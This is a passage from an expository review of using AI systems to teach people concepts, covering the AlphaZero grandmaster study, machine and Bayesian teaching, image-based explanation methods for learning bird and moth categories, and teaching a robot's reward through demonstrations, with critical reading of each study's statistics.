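Layer 19 is the last layer of the network's main body, and layer 23 belongs to the part that proposes moves. The rank for AlphaZero's games is higher by 412 (about 5%) at layer 19 and by 227 (about 3.5%) at layer 23. The input rank for AlphaZero's games is slightly lower, so greater variety in the raw positions doesn't explain the difference. Schut and colleagues took the higher ranks as a sign that new concepts were most likely to be in those two layers, and searched there.

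They then gave each concept vector a novelty score. From each set of games they extracted a list of basis directions, ordered by how much of the variation in the activations each one accounts for. They tried to rebuild the concept vector as a weighted sum of the first k directions from the human games, and again from AlphaZero's:

novelty = (error when rebuilding v from k human directions) − (error when rebuilding v from k AlphaZero directions)

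The error is the squared distance between the concept vector and its best reconstruction. A positive score means that the vector can be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's games. Both reconstructions use the same number of directions, because AlphaZero's larger set would otherwise have an automatic advantage. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and about 17 would pass both.

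A positive novelty score means that a direction is more prominent when AlphaZero's network processes AlphaZero's games than when it processes human games. It doesn't show that the concept is new to people, because games record only the moves they played. A grandmaster may know an idea well but avoid it, perhaps because it is too risky when time is short or because an easier move is good enough against a human opponent. The score could also reflect a difference in style that has no strategic value, although the teachability filter should have removed most of these.

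Schut and colleagues scored novelty numerically because they found it hard to judge any other way. Almost any advanced concept resembles something players already know, and describing it in existing words would make it sound even more familiar. The score avoids arguments about resemblance, but it measures something narrower than whether people know the concept.

### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

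To test whether people could learn the surviving concepts, the researchers recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles and in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. They chose such strong players because of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's argument that people learn best when they work on what they can do with help but not yet alone. The very best players were the most likely to be close enough to AlphaZero's concepts to learn them this way.

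The study had three phases. In phase 1, each grandmaster tried to find the right continuation in a set of positions. In phase 2, the grandmaster saw the same positions again with the lines of play AlphaZero's search had calculated. In phase 3, the grandmaster worked on new positions that illustrated the same concepts. According to the preprint, Schut and colleagues allowed two hours each for phases 1 and 3 and one hour for phase 2.

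Each phase had four puzzles per concept, and each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. No two grandmasters had the same ones, because the researchers couldn't tell in advance which concepts people would be able to learn and wanted to try as many as possible. They didn't tell the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together, and they gave no written explanations. Chess coaches often teach a theme through a set of puzzles, and this format avoided the risk that a bad description would make a good concept harder to learn.

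All four players solved more puzzles in phase 3 than in phase 1:

| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +1 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +11 |

The players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. The last figure fits 7 of 16 rather than the 7 of 15 printed in the article, a minor discrepancy. The percentages make the results look more substantial than they are, because the fourth player solved only one more puzzle and all four players together solved 11 more.

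One concept that a player seems to have learned is using small preparatory moves to make an unusual sacrifice possible later. In one puzzle, the grandmaster brought White's bishop into play on e3, a sensible central square. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, where a black pawn can chase it away by stepping forward one square, and then retreats it to e3. This takes White an extra move, but the pawn's advance leaves the black king slightly less protected. Several moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen, worth nine points on the scale players use to value pieces, for a bishop and a knight, worth six together. White stands better after this trade, but would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square.

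In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares for White to give up a pawn close to White's own king. The sacrifice opens the position at a bad moment for Black, but it looks reckless because players learn not to move the pawns around their king. The grandmaster missed this idea too. After studying AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called the queen move useful but the plan to advance the pawn "not natural". The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero out of four puzzles to two out of four.

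Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They summarise the concept as using short-term tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. They also looked for connections between this concept vector and the vectors for labelled concepts. The strongest clues were links to "space", meaning how much of the board a side controls, and to recapturing pieces. These findings are some help to a researcher but not enough for a coach to build a lesson on.

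Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The researchers suggest that differences in puzzle difficulty and overthinking may have affected the results, and that some concepts may be harder to teach. With four puzzles before the lesson and four after, the study can't distinguish a concept that people can't learn from one that happened to get a hard set of puzzles.

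The players called some of the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and one described a solution as a very nice idea that is hard to spot. It is encouraging that such strong players found the moves worth studying, but we can't tell from their comments whether they learned.

### How far the scores support the claim

Luck could easily account for the result on a single concept. The researchers assigned each concept's eight puzzles to the two phases at random. Suppose a player could already solve exactly two of the eight and learned nothing from the lesson. There are 70 ways to divide the puzzles into two sets of four, and 15 of them put both solvable puzzles in the second phase. About 21% of the time, this player would go from none of four to two of four, which is the same improvement as on the concept with the queen sacrifice.

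Luck is a less convincing explanation for the total. If none of the four players had learned anything, and each would have solved the same puzzles in either phase, a rough calculation gives a one or two per cent chance that 24 or more of the 37 solved puzzles would fall in phase 3. But there were only four players, and if each had been as likely to get worse as to get better, all four would still have improved one time in 16.

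The article overstates the precision of its results. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the changes for the 13 concepts must be whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight rises, three ties and two falls, and any set of changes that fits has a standard error of at least 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 puzzles, so the interval around the average gain only narrowly excludes zero. This calculation also treats the results for the 13 concepts as independent, although they came from four people. The researchers describe the human study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one before anyone draws statistical conclusions.

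Even if the players did improve, it is unclear what they learned. There was no control group, so anything that happened between the two tests could have caused the rise. The most plausible alternative to learning the concepts is that the players changed what they were looking for. After seeing a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero plays a quiet, odd-looking move, a grandmaster might reasonably expect the next puzzle to have the same kind of answer. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that elite players already look for non-obvious ideas when they analyse, so such a hint should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. That is probably true in their own games, where most positions don't contain a hidden surprise. But every position in the puzzle set contains one, and knowing that would help even a world champion.

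The researchers controlled for this in their student models by training one copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The equivalent for people would be a group of grandmasters who study AlphaZero's lines in random positions with clear plans, then take the same phase 3 test. If they improved just as much, the gain would come from exposure to AlphaZero's style. The study had no such group because grandmasters of this strength are scarce, but the claim that people learned these particular concepts depends on the comparison.

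Kim and colleagues suggest a different kind of test that would also help, in which a person who has studied a superhuman chess concept judges whether it is present in a new position, and the answer is compared with the machine's. A general habit of looking for strange moves would help little on this test, particularly if some positions called for a strange move unrelated to the concept. The grandmasters in the study never had to tell one concept from another.

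The correct answer to each puzzle was the move AlphaZero chose. Many positions have more than one good move, and a player who chose a different one would have lost the point. According to the preprint, a right move supported by wrong reasoning also counted as a failure. This rule keeps lucky guesses from raising the scores, but it means somebody had to judge the players' free-form explanations. With so few puzzles, two or three generous or strict judgments would change the overall results.

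The study did not test the players again later, so it provides no evidence that they retained the concepts. It also did not measure whether they played better in real games, where nobody tells them that a special idea is available.

Some of the study's limits make it more likely to miss learning than to exaggerate it. A few hours is very little time to change the habits of someone who has played since childhood, and Schut and colleagues think that players with unlimited time might have understood much more. The players could read AlphaZero's lines but couldn't try their own moves and see how AlphaZero would refute them, which is how strong players normally use an engine. The researchers propose adding this. The method also looks for a single concept behind each plan, although a plan may depend on several. If the queen sacrifice needs two ideas, puzzles chosen for only one of them would confuse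 players.

The researchers suspect that these ideas surprise people because human players start with fixed expectations about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of pieces and shifts play more readily from one side of the board to the other. People also play against opponents who get tired, run short of time and make mistakes, so they may have good reasons to pass over a move that is best only against perfect defence. If that is right, a player could learn one of AlphaZero's concepts thoroughly and still be wise not to use it often.

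### Extensions since the preprint

Other researchers have followed up on the search for concepts more than on the teaching. AlphaZero's code and games are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the discovery stage on the same program. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the idea to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and comes with its code. It keeps the contrast between good and bad lines of play but replaces the separate optimisation for each concept with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. A feature that is active in the good line but not in the bad one is a candidate concept. This approach yields many candidates at once but doesn't show whether a person could learn from them.

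It is also uncertain how far such concepts apply beyond standard chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues analysed only standard positions. It studies a different network, which plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. In Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled positions, that network plays closer to amateur strength. This shows that strong play in standard chess can depend heavily on familiar patterns, though it is not evidence about AlphaZero, which uses search and was trained differently. Trying the grandmasters' new concepts in Chess960 would be a demanding test of transfer, because players could rely less on remembered positions.

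Later papers sometimes state the result more confidently than the original paper did. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) lists it among earlier findings as "machine-specific concepts transferable to humans", without mentioning the four players and 11 extra puzzles. Some of the newest work describes concepts in words instead of vectors. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) have language models describe the idea behind an engine's move, then score the description by how well the idea carries over to new positions.

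As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the grandmaster study. A repeat wouldn't require access to AlphaZero, because the 2025 article's supporting material includes every prototype the grandmasters saw. Researchers could give those puzzles to many more strong players, have half of them study AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions, and swap the two sets of puzzles for half of each group. Schut and colleagues warn that less expert players may need more than bare examples, so a failure among ordinary masters wouldn't refute the original result. A success would be more informative, because it would show that the concepts can be taught to people well below world-champion level.

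## Choosing examples that teach a person a category

The grandmasters learned from prototypes, positions that fitted a concept vector well, but nobody had calculated what a player would conclude from those positions. In machine teaching, a branch of machine learning research, the teacher chooses examples by calculating what the learner will infer from them. The teacher already knows the target, such as the boundary between two categories, and looks for the smallest set of examples that will lead the learner to it.

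Teaching a category can take a lot of work even when the teacher already knows it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who wants students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. She knows the boundaries but can't transfer them directly, so she picks specimens from which the students can work them out. An image classifier used as a teacher is more limited than the geologist because it can't describe its boundaries in words. But it can score any picture, and researchers can use those scores to choose pictures, mark their important parts, or alter them.

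### Two examples in place of a thousand

In the overview's simplest case, every item is a number between 0 and 1, and it belongs to the category if it is at or above a threshold, say 0.5. The student model, a machine learner that stands in for a person, is given the form of this rule but not the threshold's value. The goal is to locate the threshold to within 0.001.

If the student model receives random labelled items, the threshold must lie between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". With n items, the average gap between neighbours is about 1/n, so locating the threshold to within 0.001 takes roughly 1,000 items. If the student model can choose which items are labelled, it can start in the middle and halve the remaining interval each time, so ten items are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, such as 0.4995 labelled "no" and 0.5005 labelled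 "yes". Locating the threshold a thousand times more precisely would take about a million random items or 20 chosen by the student model, but the teacher would still need only two examples, placed closer together.

In general, the teacher chooses a set of examples D to

minimise risk(θ̂) + η × cost(D), where θ̂ is what the student model learns from D

The risk measures how far the student model ends up from the target. The cost may be the number of examples or the effort of taking them in, and η sets how much the cost matters. The teacher can't solve this problem without knowing how the student model turns D into θ̂.

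Two examples can also be enough when items have many measurements instead of one. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, places a flat boundary midway between the nearest examples of the two categories, so the teacher can fix any such boundary with two points that are mirror images across it. Most of the picture-based lessons described below also pair one item from each side of the boundary.

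### When the learner doesn't learn as expected

Zhu and colleagues show how badly a lesson can go wrong when the teacher misjudges the student model. Suppose the target is the line y = 2x, and the student model knows that the line passes through zero but not how steep it is. One correct example, x = 1 and y = 2, seems to settle the matter. It does if the student model simply picks the slope that fits best. But many programs use ridge regression, which also penalises steep slopes. With a penalty weight of 1, the student model picks the slope w that minimises

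(w − 2)² + w²

and the answer is w = 1, half the true slope.

A teacher who knows about the penalty can compensate by showing x = 1 with y = 4, which brings the estimate to exactly 2. But that example is false, and the overview notes that false labels may raise ethical questions in education. An honest teacher could instead show a more extreme example, such as x = 10 with y = 20, which brings the estimate to about 1.98. If the teacher doesn't know the size of the penalty, no finite set of examples is certain to teach the slope exactly, but the teacher can ask the student for predictions and estimate the penalty from them.

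People differ much more from the student model in the threshold case. Two moths just on either side of a boundary could be an ideal pair for a support vector machine, but they may look identical to a beginner. The student model was also given the relevant quantity from the start, whereas a person comparing two photographs of moths doesn't know whether to look at the wings, the antennae or the overall colour. The photographs differ in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with the species.

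Some researchers have nevertheless applied the theory directly to people. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) describes STRICT, a method by Singla and others that chooses pictures by how much they should reduce the learner's errors, assuming the learner is choosing among simple linear rules. Later versions track the learner's progress or highlight the regions of each picture that matter. But Talbot and colleagues say that few such studies have improved how people learn visual categories.

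### Bayesian teaching

Bayesian teaching allows for a learner who is unsure and changes her mind by degrees. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write the rule as

P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) P(x) ÷ Σ P_L(Θ | x′) P(x′)

Θ is the target, what the learner should come to believe, and x is a candidate example. P_L(Θ | x) is the learner model, the teacher's estimate of how strongly the learner will believe the target after seeing x. P(x) is the teacher's initial preference among examples, which might favour simple ones, and the sum runs over every example in the pool. If the teacher has no initial preference, it picks each example with a probability proportional to P_L(Θ | x). It can also always pick the most probable example instead of drawing one at random.

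An invented case shows the arithmetic. A learner is trying to recognise a species of bird and thinks its black throat and its yellow breast are equally likely to be the distinguishing mark. The throat is the right answer. The teacher has three photographs of the species and estimates how likely the learner would consider each kind of photograph if each hypothesis were true.

| Photograph (invented figures) | Likelihood if the throat is the mark | Likelihood if the breast is the mark | Learner's belief in the throat afterwards | Chance that the teacher picks it |
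|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black throat, dull breast | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Black throat, yellow breast | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Pale throat, yellow breast | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

For the first photograph, the learner's belief is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.02) = 0.90. The three beliefs add up to 1.5, so the teacher picks this photograph with probability 0.90 ÷ 1.5 = 0.60. The second photograph is the most typical portrait of the bird, but it doesn't change the learner's belief because it fits both hypotheses equally well.

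Suppose the teacher has misjudged the learner, who starts out 90% sure that the breast is the mark. The first photograph is still the best of the three, but it only brings her down to 50%. The teacher would think the lesson almost finished, while she would need another photograph of the same kind to be 90% sure of the right mark. If she never noticed throats, no number of these photographs would change her mind. Yang, Folke and Shafto argue that every method of explanation relies on some model of the learner, whether or not its designers state it, and that an inaccurate model leads to confusing explanations.

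### People expect a classifier to agree with them

One belief learners bring is that a classifier will give the same answers they would. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) measured this "belief projection" in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. They showed people a picture and two possible labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and asked which label an image classifier had chosen. The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the pictures, so a person who recognised every object and assumed the classifier did too would predict only a third of its answers correctly.

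Some participants saw only the picture and the labels. Others also saw four example pictures, two for each label, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a classifier's answer. The researchers chose the examples by Bayesian teaching. They used a modified copy of the classifier as the student model and looked for the four pictures most likely to lead the student model to the classifier's answer. Each participant made about 150 predictions and got no feedback.

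| | No explanation (76 people) | Examples and maps (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions when the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct predictions when the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Correct predictions overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly predicted the true label, so they missed two-thirds of the classifier's mistakes. With explanations, they predicted more of the mistakes but also some that didn't happen. Whether explanations improve accuracy overall therefore depends on how often the classifier is wrong. They did so in the experiment only because it included an unusually large share of mistakes. If the same rates held for a classifier that was right 80% of the time, explanations would lower people's accuracy at predicting its labels from about 75% to about 72%.

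Because the explanations also stayed on screen while people made their predictions, the experiment measured how well people can predict a classifier with help, not whether they had learned anything about the classifier or about barns. It is relevant to teaching because learners may assume the classifier relies on the same features they do, and so misread an explanation. In a separate study by Yang and colleagues, participants slightly but reliably preferred examples that Bayesian teaching rated as helpful over random or misleading ones.

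### Counterfactual images

When a beginner mistakes one bird for another, it helps to explain why it is this species rather than the one she named. A counterfactual image shows what would have to change in a picture for the classifier to predict the other species. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant. An ordinary saliency map for the auklet might highlight its crown, neck and beak, though the cormorant shares many of these features. The counterfactual explanation highlights only the beaks, because the classifier would be more likely to predict "cormorant" if the auklet's beak looked like the cormorant's.

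To find such a region, the researchers take the original picture and a second picture of the rival species. Partway through the classifier's network, each picture is a grid of 7 × 7 cells, and each cell holds the activations for one patch. They copy one cell from the rival picture over one cell of the original, run the rest of the network, and record how much the probability of the rival species rises. They try all 49 × 49 = 2,401 combinations and keep the one that raises it most, then repeat until the classifier changes its answer. Because the method swaps activations, it doesn't need to produce a realistic picture of an auklet with a cormorant's beak. The learner sees the two original photographs with the matching regions marked.

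For species that resemble each other, changing the answer took 5.3 swaps on average, so the single best swap is only part of the difference. The highlighted regions lay on the bird 97% of the time but covered the same body part in both birds only 20% of the time. In one case, the method replaced a bird's head with the other bird's long legs.

Goyal and colleagues tested these explanations on 26 graduate students in machine learning. In each session, a student learned to tell apart two species, labeled Alpha and Bravo, using nine training pictures and five test pictures. During training, one example of each species stayed in view, and students got feedback when they chose wrongly. One version of the feedback only marked the answer as wrong. Another added a saliency map from GradCAM, a standard method, and the third added the counterfactual regions. The test had no examples or feedback, so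 students had to work from memory.

Participants scored 71.1% after being told only that they were wrong, 74.3% with GradCAM and 78.8% with counterfactual explanations. The advantage of counterfactuals over plain feedback was significant only at the 87% confidence level, below the usual 95%, and their advantage over GradCAM only at 51%, which is no evidence of a difference. Nine people without a background in machine learning showed a larger gap, 61.7% against 72.4%, but they were too small a group to be conclusive. The claim in the paper's summary that people "fare better" with counterfactual explanations is stronger than these results support.

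### Hiding the rest of the picture

Students in that experiment could see both whole birds, with boxes around the important regions. A student who improved might have learned from the boxes or from something elsewhere in the pictures. *SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) removed most of this ambiguity by darkening everything outside the highlighted regions and telling learners not to be distracted by the dark parts.

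They also found the regions in a different way. A saliency map for "cardinal" tends to cover most of the bird, which doesn't help someone who has confused it with a summer tanager. SCOUT multiplies three maps together, so that the score at each location is

(importance for the right species) × (unimportance for the rival species) × (importance for the classifier's confidence)

A location scores highly only if all three factors are high. Repeating the calculation on a picture of the rival species, with the roles reversed, gives the other half of the pair. In one example, the highlighted regions are the throats and bills of two albatrosses, which are white and yellow on the Laysan albatross but black on the sooty albatross. SCOUT is also at least 50 times faster than the search through all possible swaps, which matters if a lesson has to respond to a learner's mistakes as they happen.

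The teaching experiment used two species, the Kentucky warbler and the hooded warbler (*Setophaga citrina*), which vary a good deal within each species and can't be told apart by colour alone. Learners first saw 20 pictures and could answer "don't know", and all of them gave that answer every time. They then studied ten pairs of pictures and classified 20 birds without that option. Average accuracy was 95% for learners who studied pairs with SCOUT's regions lit, 77% for those who saw the whole pictures, and 60% for those who saw randomly chosen regions lit without knowing they were random.

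The comparison with whole pictures is the most informative. Those learners could see everything the SCOUT group saw and more, yet did 18 points worse. The most likely reason is that ten pairs of photographs are too few for a beginner to discover which differences matter, and SCOUT's masks had already singled those out. The 35-point gap between the SCOUT group and learners shown random regions overstates SCOUT's benefit. A badly placed mask hides the useful features, and learners with random masks did worse than learners with no mask, so part of the gap is harm done by the random masks.

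The size of the effect is uncertain because the article doesn't report how many people took part. It also covers only one pair of birds, and some pairs are bound to suit a method better than others.

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, ran a much broader test, with 155 pairs of species and 25 paid online workers. Their method adapts the search through swaps to favour matching body parts. A swap's rating also depends on how similar the two patches are, as measured by a second network that was trained on unlabelled pictures and tends to group wings with wings and heads with heads. On their species pairs, this raised the share of swaps that matched the same part from 8% to 22% when each explanation used a single picture of the other species.

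The lessons followed SCOUT's design, but the researchers blurred the rest of each picture instead of darkening it. They also called the species A and B, because a name such as "red-headed woodpecker" would give away the answer. Workers studied ten pairs of pictures and then classified the test pictures.

| Method | Accuracy, random picture pairs | Accuracy, pairs chosen for better part-matching by the new method |
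|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 77.4% | 62.8% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 80.5% | 82.1% |

On random pictures the new method was only three or four points ahead, and the paper gives no margins of error. The second column exaggerates the method's general advantage because the researchers selected pictures on which it matched body parts better. On them, scores with the new method barely changed, but scores with the other two fell by more than 12 points, which suggests how much mismatched parts can hurt. A learner who sees one bird's wing beside another bird's head, with everything else blurred, has no matching parts to compare.

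SCOUT also averaged only 77% across many pairs, well below the 95% it achieved on one. The lower figure is probably a better guide for a new pair of species, although it is not a failed replication, because the two experiments used different learners, networks and pictures.

Vandenhende and colleagues included no group that studied whole pictures, so we don't know whether 80.5% is better than people would manage by looking at ten ordinary pairs of photographs. Masking makes explanations easy to compare with one another because learners have little else to go on, but it also makes every method depend heavily on the quality of its regions.

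### Choosing and altering the pictures

L-WISE, a method from Talbot and colleagues, leaves the whole picture visible but alters it. With an ordinary classifier, tiny changes to the pixels can greatly raise the score for a category while the picture looks the same to a person. L-WISE therefore needs a network trained to resist such changes, which researchers can produce by including altered pictures in its training. Changing that network's score requires altering features that people notice too.

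For each picture, the network gives the correct category a raw score, called a logit. People are more likely to recognise pictures with higher scores, so L-WISE uses the score to rank pictures from easy to hard. Talbot and colleagues also calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score, then adjust the pixels in small steps up to a fixed limit. In the lessons, they lowered the scores of the competing categories as well. The altered pictures are mild caricatures. On one species of moth, for example, the spots on the wings grow larger.

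They first tried this on pictures of familiar animals, which they showed to 62 people for 17 milliseconds each. Enhancement raised accuracy from 75% to as much as 84%, while ordinary contrast and lighting filters made no significant difference even though they changed the pictures more. In that experiment, people were tested on the enhanced pictures themselves. The learning experiments then tested whether people who practised on enhanced pictures would do better on ordinary ones.

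Beginners learned to distinguish four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or benign from precancerous colon tissue. Each category had a randomly assigned Greek name so that its real name couldn't give them clues. They trained on 128 pictures in blocks of 16 and saw the correct answer after each picture. The control group saw randomly chosen, unaltered pictures throughout training. In the first block, the L-WISE group saw only pictures from the easiest tenth, with the strongest enhancement. The next blocks gradually introduced harder pictures and halved the enhancement each time, until the last two blocks used random, unaltered pictures, as in the control group. Both groups then took a test without feedback on 40 new pictures, which were randomly chosen and unaltered.

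To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers also tested enhancement and selection separately, and tried each with the order of the pictures shuffled.

| Training pictures | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random, unaltered (control) | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, with enhancement fading | 58% | 45% |
| The same enhanced pictures, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
| Selected, from easy to hard | 49% | 44% |
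| The same selected pictures, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| L-WISE (both, in order) | 60% | 47% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy in either task. The article reports gains of 33–72%, measured as a share of the control group's margin above guessing. For skin lesions, the 72% gain is a rise from 38% to 47% accuracy. These improvements are useful, and extra study time can't explain them, because the L-WISE groups got through the same number of training pictures 20–23% faster than the control groups.

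Most groups had about 30 people. Their margins of error, around three percentage points, are probably too small, since they are about what one would get if every answer came from a different person. The 13-point difference for moths is large enough that this is unlikely to matter, but the smaller differences between versions are less certain.

Going from easy to hard mattered less than the theory behind the method suggests. Enhancement worked better when it faded over time, but selection worked at least as well when the researchers shuffled the pictures, and significantly better for moths. Selection seems to help because learners see clearer pictures on average. Learners taught with the full method were not significantly more accurate than those taught with fading enhancement alone or with selected pictures in shuffled order. A teacher could therefore get most of the gain in accuracy by choosing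 clear examples, without altering the pictures.

Clear examples can also hide the variety within a category. Strong enhancement tends to turn all harmless moles into smooth, even blobs. This brings out the contrast with melanoma, which is often irregular, but it hides how varied harmless moles are. Choosing the easiest pictures could have the same effect if they all come from a narrow part of the category. The skin pictures came from a collection in which most patients had pale skin, and Talbot and colleagues warn that learners could absorb that bias. They recommend investigating the problem before anyone trains doctors this way.

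A more ambitious approach generates a new picture. Wang and Vasconcelos avoided this in 2020 because programs could then convincingly alter only pictures of simple subjects, such as handwritten digits and faces. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) uses a modern image generator to turn a picture of one category into a picture of another while keeping the rest of the individual the same. The learner can then compare a butterfly with an altered version of itself, without the distracting differences in pose and lighting found between photographs of two butterflies. For the viceroy butterfly, the pairs highlight a line across the wings and a smaller head with fewer dots.

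Chiquier and colleagues intend the method for categories whose differences even experts find hard to describe, and they applied it in six areas, including medical images and black hole simulations. The method comes closest to producing the ideal pair from the theory of machine teaching, two items that differ only in what separates the categories. However, the generator may add differences that don't exist in nature, and a beginner can't recognise them. A fair test of such a lesson has to use real pictures and, as in the SCOUT experiment, include a group that studied ordinary pairs.

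### A category or a cue

The bird lessons ended with unaided tests, so learners did learn something, but it may have been narrow. Someone who has learned that the sooty albatross has a black throat and the Laysan albatross a white one can sort pictures of those two species perfectly, but she would probably mistake a third species with a black throat for a sooty albatross. A test with two possible answers can't reveal this mistake.

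Counterfactual explanations may encourage such narrow learning because they describe a difference between two species. Goyal and colleagues found that the most important region of the original picture stayed the same 78% of the time when they changed the rival picture but kept the rival species, and only 42% of the time when they changed the rival species. The 200 species in their collection form 19,900 pairs, which is too many to learn one at a time. Most pairs are easy to tell apart, so birdwatchers don't need to learn them all, but they do need to know which cue distinguishes a species from each one it resembles.

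The moth and lesion tasks were harder to pass with a single cue, because learners had to choose among four categories. The L-WISE tests also used pictures that learners had never seen. Vandenhende and colleagues tested people on pictures they had already seen before the lesson. This gave people a second look at the pictures, but the weakness is minor because nobody had told them the answers and they had all replied "don't know". The SCOUT article doesn't specify whether its 20 final pictures were new.

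None of the L-WISE or bird experiments offered "none of these" as an answer or included a similar category that learners hadn't studied. Either change would help distinguish knowledge of a category from a rule that only tells the studied categories apart. The tests also came straight after the lessons, so they can't show whether the learning lasted.

The labels in these tasks came from existing collections of birds, moths and medical images, so the scores measure correct answers, which is an advantage over tests that reward agreement with the agent. However, the experiments taught distinctions that experts had already drawn. The classifiers were used to choose what to show beginners, and any careful observer of moths could point out the enlarged wing spots. Teaching a visual sign that only a classifier had detected would be a stronger demonstration, but it would need independent confirmation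 that the sign is real, such as a laboratory test or the patient's later diagnosis.

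## Teaching a robot's policy through demonstrations

Someone who works beside a robot needs to know what it will do, which often depends on a trade-off. For example, a robot delivering packages across a yard with patches of mud might go around the mud when the detour is short and drive through it when the detour is long. The people nearby would want to know how long the detour has to be before the robot drives through the mud.

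A simple reward for such a robot is a weighted sum:

reward = w_mud × (patches of mud crossed) + w_charge × (battery recharges) + w_step × (steps taken)

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) used reward weights in the ratio −3, 3.5 and −1, so crossing a patch of mud lowers the total reward as much as taking three steps. The robot always takes the route with the highest total reward. Learners have to predict that route in yards they haven't seen, which is a form of simulation accuracy. Because the reward defines how good a route is, predicting the robot's route is the same task as finding the best one.

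Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, give several reasons why telling a person the robot's reward, such as "mud is as bad as three steps", might not be enough. A reward may have too many weights to keep in mind, and the features a neural network uses may mean nothing to a person. Even someone who understands every weight may not be able to work out the best route from them. A demonstration shows the behaviour that results from the trade-off.

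Sanneman and Shah expected a list of weights to work better for simple rewards and demonstrations to work better for complex ones, but their paper only proposes an experiment to test this. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Sukkerd and others which suggests that people understand a robot better when demonstrations accompany the numbers. The experiments below used rewards with only three weights, where a list should do best, but none had a group that simply received the weights. They compare ways of demonstrating, so they don't show whether demonstrations work better than a list.

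Choosing good demonstrations requires an assumption about how people learn from them. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour the reward that would explain it, and many researchers think people do something similar. A manager who sees a new employee arrive on time every day concludes that he values punctuality and expects him to be prompt elsewhere. On this view, a learner who watches the robot first infers the robot's reward weights, then uses them to plan in a new yard.

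### From a detour to an inequality

A demonstration is informative because of what the robot could have done instead. Suppose the shortest route takes n steps and crosses one patch of mud, and the robot takes n + 2 steps to avoid it. If each step costs 1 and the mud costs m, the robot's choice implies

n + 2 ≤ n + m, so m ≥ 2

In a second yard, the way round takes four extra steps, and the robot drives through the mud:

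n + m ≤ n + 4, so m ≤ 4

The two demonstrations together show that the robot's penalty for crossing a patch of mud is between two and four steps. More demonstrations of this kind would not narrow the range, because any two routes between the same points on a grid differ by an even number of steps, so a three-step detour can't occur. If the robot took an eight-step detour to avoid three patches, the lower limit would rise to 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.7. But a learner who thinks the penalty is 2.5 steps already predicts the robot correctly whenever a single patch is in the way.

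With more features, the same comparison becomes

w · (μ_chosen − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

where w is the list of weights and each μ counts the mud, recharges and steps along a route. The inequalities that Schut and colleagues used to find concept vectors have the same form, but a computer solved those, whereas here a person has to do it by watching.

Doubling every weight would leave the robot's behaviour unchanged, so demonstrations can reveal only the ratios between weights. Lee and colleagues therefore represent each possible set of weights as a point on a sphere. Each inequality rules out part of the surface, and the area that remains measures how uncertain a perfect reasoner would still be.

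### Easy demonstrations first

A perfect reasoner needs only the few demonstrations that leave the smallest area. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that these would be too hard for people because they fall right where the robot would switch to a different route. They ran two online experiments with a total of 162 people. Each person learned about three small grid worlds and drew the best route through six new layouts of each. One world was the muddy yard, another had two goals with different rewards, and in the third the robot could save effort by picking up a skateboard.

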